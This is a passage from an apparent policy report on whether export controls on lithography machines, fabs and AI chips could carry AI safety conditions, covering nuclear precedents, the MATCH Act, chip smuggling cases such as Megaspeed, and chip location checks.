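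CoCom experimented with conditions in its last years. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) records that CoCom decided in 1990 to eventually ease controls for countries that posed less of a threat and had safeguards against diversion of the technology. CoCom's members also asked newly industrialising countries to adopt export controls, and the United States offered easier licensing in return. But these conditions were meant to stop technology leaking to adversaries, and the report found no CoCom-wide reward for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing.

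The nuclear bargain is not very reciprocal. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France do not have to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, though each has accepted some inspections. Other countries have complained about this for decades, but most have accepted the bargain, perhaps because they also gain from knowing that their neighbours are being inspected.

India did not accept the full-scope condition. It stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and built most of its reactors itself. By 2008 it was so short of uranium that many of its reactors were running well below capacity. On 6 September that year, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the condition at the request of the United States. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA. It also repeated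 its voluntary promise not to test. The exemption provides for consultations if problems arise, but it does not automatically cut off supply if India tests again.

Supporters could point out that 34 years of denial had not changed India's position and that the deal opened 14 of the 22 power reactors India had built or was building to inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel for those reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. The exception also weakened the rule elsewhere. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and rejects full-scope safeguards. It said that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered the first of them. Other members doubted this but could do little about it. The full-scope condition still applies to other buyers, but the United States, which had done most to create it, had shown that a country with a large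 market and value as an ally could obtain an exception. Other governments will remember that if anyone offers them a similar bargain over chips.

### Compliance and imitation

The American fuel cut-off at Tarapur failed because France could replace the fuel. A state can try to prevent this by extending its controls to goods in other countries, as the United States does with the foreign direct product rule. Wrubel notes that the United States was the only CoCom member to control re-exports, and that some allies thought this infringed their sovereignty. In 1982 the Reagan administration went further and forbade European companies to use American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver the equipment anyway, and the administration withdrew the ban within five months.

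Companies are more likely to comply with export controls when they need the controlling state's supplies and their own government does not order them to resist. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because TSMC's factories could not run without American tools. The Chinese government had no influence over TSMC's choice and looked for goods it could control in the same way.

China's main attempt to control exports from other countries came on 9 October 2025. Under new rules, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes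 that the rules resemble American semiconductor controls. The timing also suggests retaliation, because ten days earlier the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. But imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because China had already restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan, and had passed a law with extraterritorial provisions in 2020.

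China quickly won concessions with the new controls. After talks at the end of October 2025, the United States suspended its ownership rule and China suspended the October controls, each for a year. The part of the controls that covered foreign-made goods had not yet taken effect, so no one knows how many foreign companies would have obeyed it. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes the extension as part of a wider truce before an expected meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

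Other Chinese controls remain in force. Global Rift reports that exporters still need licences for seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets. China also still bans sales of dual-use goods to the American military, although it has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

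The United States and China have both used these controls as leverage in negotiations, and neither has asked the other for anything related to AI safety. If the United States attached a safety condition to chip exports, China could respond with a condition on magnet exports, and each side would have to decide whether the safety rule was worth the disruption.

### How long controls last

Supporters of export controls can argue that the visible failures are misleading. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead, and so came under sanctions, mostly had little to lose. If export controls work the same way, judging them by the countries under embargo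 will understate their effect, because it leaves out the countries that were deterred.

Controls should also work better when there are few suppliers, since a buyer goes without only if all of them refuse. If each of n suppliers independently refuses with probability r, the chance that the buyer gets nothing is rⁿ. With r at 0.9, that chance is 73% for three suppliers, 53% for six and 0.2% for 59. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes a nuclear-style agreement on chips, Belfield (2024) counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Companies in one country usually follow the same government's decision, so controls on nuclear goods are more likely to succeed than this calculation implies, but having few suppliers is still a large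 advantage.

The physicist R. Scott Kemp argues against this view in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He says small teams could build basic uranium centrifuges with 1960s technology, so a lack of desire, more than a lack of equipment, must explain why most countries have no nuclear weapons. Advanced chips are much harder to make than basic centrifuges, but demand for them is high.

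Controls also give buyers a reason to find other suppliers, and sellers lose business as a result. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The companies lost Chinese customers without finding enough new ones elsewhere, and their market value fell by $857 million on average, or about $130 billion in total. The researchers also saw signs that China was buying more from domestic and other foreign suppliers. The revenue the American companies lost might otherwise have paid for research that kept them ahead.

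Rare earths offer a longer record, because China's export restrictions date from 2010. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that the restrictions set off a surge of innovation and exports outside China in industries that rely heavily on rare earths. China's share of world mining fell from about 97% in 2010 to about 70% in 2024, according to US Geological Survey data. Yet China still refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift. Other countries reopened mines fairly quickly but made much less progress in refining, which requires specialised skills and is hard to do profitably at China's prices. A control on a difficult step can therefore outlast controls on the easier steps around it by many years.

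An embargo can succeed even if it only delays a rival, but a safety condition has to last as long as the danger does. Offering to supply chips in return for inspections should at least reduce a buyer's need to make its own. But a country that has already spent years under an embargo will probably keep building its own chip industry in case the supplier changes its mind.

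## Lithography machines

China has worked for years to replace foreign chipmaking tools, and it is probably furthest behind in lithography. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and also makes most immersion DUV machines, the most precise kind of DUV. Lithography is therefore the most concentrated link in the AI supply chain, but it is also far upstream of the training runs that a safety rule would govern.

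### How the machines print a layer

An immersion DUV machine shines 193-nanometre laser light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. A column of lenses shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer. The machine exposes a small rectangle, shifts the wafer and exposes the next one. A film of water between the last lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35.

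In the Rayleigh formula, k₁ cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion machine therefore cannot print lines narrower than 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, in one exposure. For a standard EUV machine, the limit is about 10 nanometres.

EUV light is much harder to produce and handle. The machine fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber and hits each one twice with a carbon dioxide laser. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten reflections.

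### Why one company makes every EUV machine

Intel and other American chipmakers began a joint EUV programme with three US national laboratories in 1997. The US government let ASML join but kept out its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon. ASML bought the main American lithography company in 2001 and Cymer, ASML's light-source supplier, in 2013. Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for the research. Even so, chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019, and Nikon had given up on it by then. A new competitor would have to repeat two decades of work to enter a market of a few dozen machines a year.

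The parts come from several countries, and this gives several governments a hold on the finished machine.

| Part or service | Main supplier | Country |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | ASML's Cymer unit | United States |
| Laser that hits the tin | Trumpf | Germany |
| Mirrors and lenses | Carl Zeiss SMT | Germany |
| DUV laser | Cymer; Gigaphoton | United States; Japan |
| Final assembly | ASML | Netherlands |
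| Light-sensitive film and blank masks | Several firms | Mostly Japan |
| Maintenance, spare parts and software | ASML | Netherlands, with engineers stationed near customers |

### Controls before 2026

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first sale at the last minute in 2019. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy, and spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. They have used these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend accelerators, by exposing each layer several times. This method ruins more chips.

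The United States, the Netherlands and Japan then tightened their DUV rules. They had no joint committee like the one that ran the Cold War embargo, so each government wrote its own list. In October 2022 the US government barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Japan began licensing 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's newer immersion machines that September.

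A month later the United States claimed authority over shipments of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, so ASML had to apply to The Hague rather than Washington for licenses. Dutch ministers could call this a national decision, although they had adopted a restriction the United States had already imposed.

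### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would turn that kind of pressure into a statutory deadline. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in April 2026. Allies that make chipmaking tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, would have 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If a country missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment from that country's companies.

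The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers all immersion DUV machines and several other kinds of tool throughout China, except at existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. It also covers exports of almost any chipmaking item to advanced Chinese fabs, Chinese toolmakers and five named groups, including Huawei and the foundry SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the five groups as restricted entities by statute.

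Under the usual American rule, a foreign product bound for China comes under US export law when controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value. The MATCH Act would lower that threshold to zero. It would also cover any machine that contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. Alternatively, the Commerce Department could restrict the use of essential components, for example by forbidding ASML from putting Californian light sources in machines for China.

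The bill defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and advice, whether an engineer visits the fab or helps remotely. ASML would therefore lose the right to maintain many machines it has already sold.

A substitute text in the House, which the bill's sponsor Michael Baumgartner offered in April, is somewhat more patient.

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
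| Possible extension | Up to 90 days, once | Up to 60 days, once |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both versions of the MATCH Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) and the Senate bill, would let the United States lift its controls from an ally that adopts equivalent ones. Both would also require officials to restore the controls within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules. Neither version gives a Chinese fab any way to qualify for equipment, whatever the fab does about AI safety. The act thus serves to deny equipment, but it would create some of the legal mechanisms that a safety condition would need.

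### The Dutch refusal and the sponsors' case

In November, the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that he thought ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed.

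The Dutch government does not object to export controls as such. After talks in Washington in June, Sjoerdsma argued that they work best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own stake, as the home of Zeiss and Trumpf.

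ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. But John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market anyway.

Both men expect China to make its own machines, but they disagree about whether imports delay that. Both arguments have some merit. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse domestic machine, and domestic toolmakers need demanding customers to improve. But Chinese engineers can also study imported machines, and fabs can use them to make AI chips in the meantime. The EUV ban gives Moolenaar some support, since by late 2025, six years after the blocked sale, China still had no EUV machine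 making chips. DUV machines are easier to copy, so a ban on them would probably delay China less.

China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. IO+ estimates that $1 billion to $1.5 billion in servicing revenue and up to $9 billion in total sales are at risk.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, but neither chamber had passed it by early December. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. On 7 December, trend's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma would fly to the United States that Wednesday to persuade Washington to drop it.

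### China's own machines

The evidence on Chinese lithography is patchy because the companies and the government disclose little. China certainly makes older kinds of DUV machine. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment has sold models for chips of the 90-nanometre generation, and in September 2024 the industry ministry listed a domestic machine that can print features of 65 nanometres or less, though it is much less capable than an immersion machine.

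China's ability to make immersion machines is less certain. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. The machine was meant to make 28-nanometre chips, and more advanced ones by exposing each layer several times. According to the report, SMIC was unlikely to use it in production before 2027. A machine in testing can be far from ready for production, because a fab needs one that runs nearly all day and aligns each layer with the last to within a few nanometres.

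The best account of China's EUV work is a December 2025 Reuters investigation based on unnamed sources. It described a prototype in Shenzhen that a team including former ASML engineers had completed early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. It seems fairly likely that the prototype exists, but the dates are much less certain. ASML took well over a decade to get from its first prototypes to machines that chipmakers could use in mass production, though a follower with experienced staff might do it faster.

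These reports are at least a year old, and the machines may have improved since. They suggest that a condition on immersion DUV sales could become much less effective within a few years, while one on EUV sales could remain effective into the 2030s.

### Why a ban takes years to work

Lithography machines last for decades with proper care. A ban on sales stops a country from adding more but leaves it with the machines it already has.

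Suppose a country has 300 immersion machines and would buy 60 more each year without a ban. After one year of a ban, it has 300 machines instead of 360, or 17% fewer. After five years, it has 300 instead of 600, or 50% fewer. Stockpiles delay the effect further. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

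Ending maintenance would hurt Chinese fabs sooner, because it affects machines already in use. IO+ says that without ASML's help, the share of working chips these fabs produce would fall within 12 to 18 months, but it does not name a source for the estimate. Chinese engineers might keep some machines running by taking parts from others. Critics of the MATCH Act warn that a maintenance ban would give these engineers a reason to take the machines apart and copy them.

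The delay weakens lithography as a penalty for breaking a safety rule. In the earlier example, a developer weighed a gain of 10 units from skipping a test against an expected loss of 20. If the loss arrives three years later and the developer values it 30% less for each year of delay, it counts for 20 × 0.7³, or about 6.9, so the developer would skip the test. A government that thought it was a year away from a decisive lead in AI would discount the loss even more steeply.

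### Could a toolmaker carry a safety condition?

Maintenance is the most promising place to attach a condition, because customers need it continually. The arrangement might work as follows:

1. A group of states agrees on what fabs must declare and sets up an inspectorate.
2. The Dutch government makes its export licences for machines, spare parts and technical help conditional on inspection.
3. Inspectors visit the fab and report to the Dutch licensing office.
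4. If the fab turns them away, the office suspends the licences and ASML withdraws its engineers.

The Netherlands would probably have the legal power to attach safety conditions to exports of lithography machines. EU law lets member states add their own export controls for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government did so for DUV machines in 2023. ASML would also have the technical means to enforce such conditions, since Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

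ASML should not do the inspecting. It would lose revenue whenever it reported a customer, and its engineers have no expertise in AI safety. They can learn how many wafers a machine has exposed, which helps to estimate a fab's output, but not who will buy the chips or what the buyers will do with them. Even an independent inspector inside the fab could verify only production and first sales. A model's safety tests happen at another company, perhaps in another country, and a fab can't make promises for a developer it has never dealt with.

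A Chinese fab would also have good reason to refuse, because its production methods are among its most valuable secrets and it would expect foreign inspectors to pass them on. People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) describes Chinese regulations of April 2026 that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that reach unlawfully beyond their own borders. A Dutch condition on a Dutch company might be easier to defend than an American one, but ASML could still face penalties in China for breaking its service contracts.

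If the MATCH Act passes first, the offer of maintenance in exchange for inspections may come too late. A fab that has already lost its maintenance loses nothing more by refusing inspectors, unless it has a credible promise that the engineers will return. The Senate bill's policy of refusal rules out such a promise. The House version's presumption of refusal might let officials make an exception, but Congress would do better to write one into the law.

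### How lithography does on the six tests

| Test | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong: ASML is the only supplier | Moderate: Nikon also sells them, and China already has more than 300 from ASML |
| Visibility | Good for the machine, poor for how developers use its chips | The same, though older machines are harder to trace |
| Fit | Moderate: the best AI chips need EUV, but so do phone chips | Weak: most of the chips they print have nothing to do with AI |
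| Authority | Strong in law, but no government has tried to use it for AI safety | Disputed between the Netherlands and the United States |
| Staying power | Probably until at least 2030 | Perhaps only a few years |
| Reciprocity | Absent today, but possible | Absent today, but possible |

The good rating for tracing EUV machines needs some qualification. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant attention from ASML, so it should be almost impossible to lose track of. But NL Times reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, claimed one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied.

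If the Netherlands put a reciprocal inspection condition on maintenance for both EUV and immersion DUV machines, it would reach the chip supply of both leading AI powers, which no American export control does. The world's EUV machines, in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, print the chips that American developers use, and China's advanced fabs depend on immersion DUV. But the United States could retaliate by withholding the light sources that Cymer makes in San Diego, so the Dutch could hardly impose such a rule without American consent.

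## Chip factories and the chips they make

A halt in chip deliveries takes effect sooner than a ban on the machines that print chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a cloud company that got no new chips for a year would end it with about 62% less capacity than a rival that started with the same amount and grew at the average rate. In the earlier example of a ban on lithography machines, the shortfall took five years to reach 50%.

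Chips are also much closer to the training runs that a safety rule would govern. But they are hard to track, because companies ship millions of them and buyers can resell them.

### What a fab can certify

A fab knows how many wafers it has processed, which design it printed on them and which company placed the order. To turn wafers into a number of accelerators, an inspector also needs the size of each die (a single chip before packaging) and the share of dies that work. A standard estimate of how many dies fit on a round wafer is

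N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63. If 70% of them work, 1,000 wafers produce about 44,000 working dies. A fab that told inspectors the figure was 60% could hide about 6,300 of these. Inspectors would therefore need the test results for finished wafers, which fabs guard closely because the results reveal how good their production process is.

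Inspectors would have few factories to visit. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities able to make chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. Inspectors could also tell an AI accelerator from a phone processor fairly easily, because the accelerator is several times larger. But a foundry knows only its own customer, and that customer may be buying for someone else.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

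In October 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

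The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials in a March 2025 report that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei now had them. Huawei's later 910C uses two such dies, so the supply was enough for about a million accelerators, minus any that failed in packaging.

TSMC presumably knew exactly how many dies it had made, so a register built from its records would have listed the correct number but named the wrong customer.

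Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If a foundry's profit is half the sale price, the maximum fine makes a deliberate breach unprofitable once the chance of detection passes 25%. Fines do less to stop a foundry that does not know who its real customer is, unless the law also gives it a reason to find out.

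### The foundry due-diligence rule

The US Commerce Department's licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, supplied that reason in January 2025. Under its foundry due-diligence rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below is a data-centre accelerator powerful enough to come under the controls. The rule reaches foundries in Taiwan and South Korea because they use American tools. It originally gave them three main ways to rebut the presumption:

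- The chip's designer is on a US government list of approved companies, or has a temporary "authorised" status that obliges the foundry to vet it and report the sales.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An H100 has 80 billion and a recent iPhone processor has about 20 billion, so for now the transistor count separates AI chips from phone chips well.

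The presumption puts the burden of proof on the foundry. TSMC would now need evidence to fill an order like Sophgo's, even if nothing about the customer looked wrong. But a Chinese company could still set up a small design firm in a third country and try to satisfy an approved packager there.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those places and restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters can matter as well as the designer's own location,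 which makes a subsidiary outside those places less useful.

The change also burdens honest firms. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that chipmakers had used a fast track through approved packagers for orders from third-country designers, and that the change sharply cuts it back. The article describes concern for Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies.

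The foundry rule does not concern AI safety, but a safety rule could work the same way. A foundry would presume that every large accelerator is going to a data centre that refuses inspection. The designer could rebut that presumption by registering the chip and naming a buyer that has agreed to inspection.

### Memory and packaging as a second count

An inspector who distrusts a fab's figures can check them against memory deliveries. Nearly all leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, and each model takes a fixed number of stacks. An H100 has five working stacks. Suppose memory makers report delivering 50,000 stacks to a packaging plant that declares 8,000 finished H100s. Those processors account for 40,000 stacks, and the plant should be able to show inspectors the other 10,000 in storage or scrap. If it can't, it may have finished up to 2,000 undeclared H100s.

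This check is strong because the memory and the dies usually come from different companies, often in different countries. Hiding an accelerator would require the fab, the memory maker and the packager to falsify their records consistently. Packagers already do some of this checking when they confirm transistor counts under the foundry rule.

The memory count misses accelerators that don't use high-bandwidth memory, such as some Nvidia chips for running models, which use ordinary graphics memory. The count would also become less reliable if Chinese companies made high-bandwidth memory themselves. The United States has required licences for sales of this memory to China since December 2024, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own in new accelerators.

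### How much China's own fabs make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000, many of them containing dies from the TSMC stockpile. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

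Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's accelerators would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's that year, falling to about 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved. All these estimates are at least a year old, and Huawei and its foundry SMIC do not publish the figures needed to check them.

The success of denial depends on whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, and by McGuire's figures it was falling further behind. A safety agreement would instead need an accurate count of chips. Production estimates for 2025 differ by 600,000 chips, and a register can't be more accurate than the production figures it uses. To verify those figures, foreign inspectors would need access to SMIC's fabs, which no foreign government can currently compel.

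### Diversion

After fabrication and packaging, an accelerator usually goes to a server maker, perhaps to a distributor, and then to a data centre. Each sale is a chance to lose track of it. For example, a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, though its maker, Gigabyte, said it had sent the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes evidence from the buyers' side.

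Criminal cases give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, smuggled between October 2024 and May 2025 with falsified shipping papers. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

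Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) judged that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That share includes lawful use, because renting was often legal. The wide range for 2024 shows how hard it is to track chips using only trade data, court records and resale prices.

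### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023 for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Grunewald writes that Megaspeed has deep ties to China and rents its chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American authorities are investigating whether it broke export-control law. The allegation that it also smuggled chips into China remains unproven.

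According to a chronology published by the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. That June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. It did not announce charges against the company in its statement of 17 November 2026.

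Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and takes export law seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors. Malaysia is looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported AI hardware on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

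Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed may not have stopped the company's supply of chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that the imports continued after Nvidia had cut the company off. Some of those chips could have been in transit already or come from other sellers. Whatever the investigators conclude, a safety rule whose penalty depends on withholding chips has to cover server makers and distributors as well as the chip designer.

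More than a year after agents visited the site, the company is still commissioning a count of its own processors. If a working register had existed, inspectors could have arrived with a list of serial numbers and finished in days.

The investigation has also become a political dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that senior House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia contacted its investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. In its statement, the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or officials. An AI inspectorate run by one government would face similar suspicions if that country's companies were among the sellers.

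### Checking where a chip is

The simplest location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. The server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance D to the chip satisfies

D ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the round-trip time. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A reply from a chip in Shanghai would take at least about 25 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because ordinary networks add delays, so the owner of a chip that keeps replying slowly would have to allow an in-person inspection.

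Ansari cites research estimating that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. H100s already have secure hardware that could sign the replies. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software, which smugglers would not install.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose location signals, or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite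 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), attestations from companies. An attestation is only a promise, so the law's effect depends heavily on which option the department picks. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that audits would need to be random or at short notice, since an owner who knows the date can prepare.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. As of early December, the act was not law, but senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott has endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim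 Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Even a perfect location check would not show who was renting the chip or what it was computing, and near a border it might not show which country the chip was in.

### China's objections to tracking

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a weaker accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

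This may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wants its companies to buy Huawei's accelerators. But the fear is reasonable. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some server shipments they thought likely to reach China. A government that depends on foreign chips also has to consider that a location-checking feature could later be extended to switch chips off.

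Ansari finds that this objection is political and that better engineering will not remove it. Remote disabling would give control of essential infrastructure to the few states that make the chips. Some researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone could use it, though nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail. China would have to concede less under a check that only reports location, has a published design, and uses the same hardware in Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Washington would then have to accept that Chinese officials could learn where American chips were.

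### Twenty hardware mechanisms

Location checks are one of 20 mechanisms that Ansari collected from the research on hardware and AI governance. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The paper grades each on technical readiness, and some receive more than one grade because a basic version is ready but a stronger one is not.

| Grade | What it means | Examples |
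|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A functional prototype or working system exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Meters that count computation on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in the hardware |
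| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

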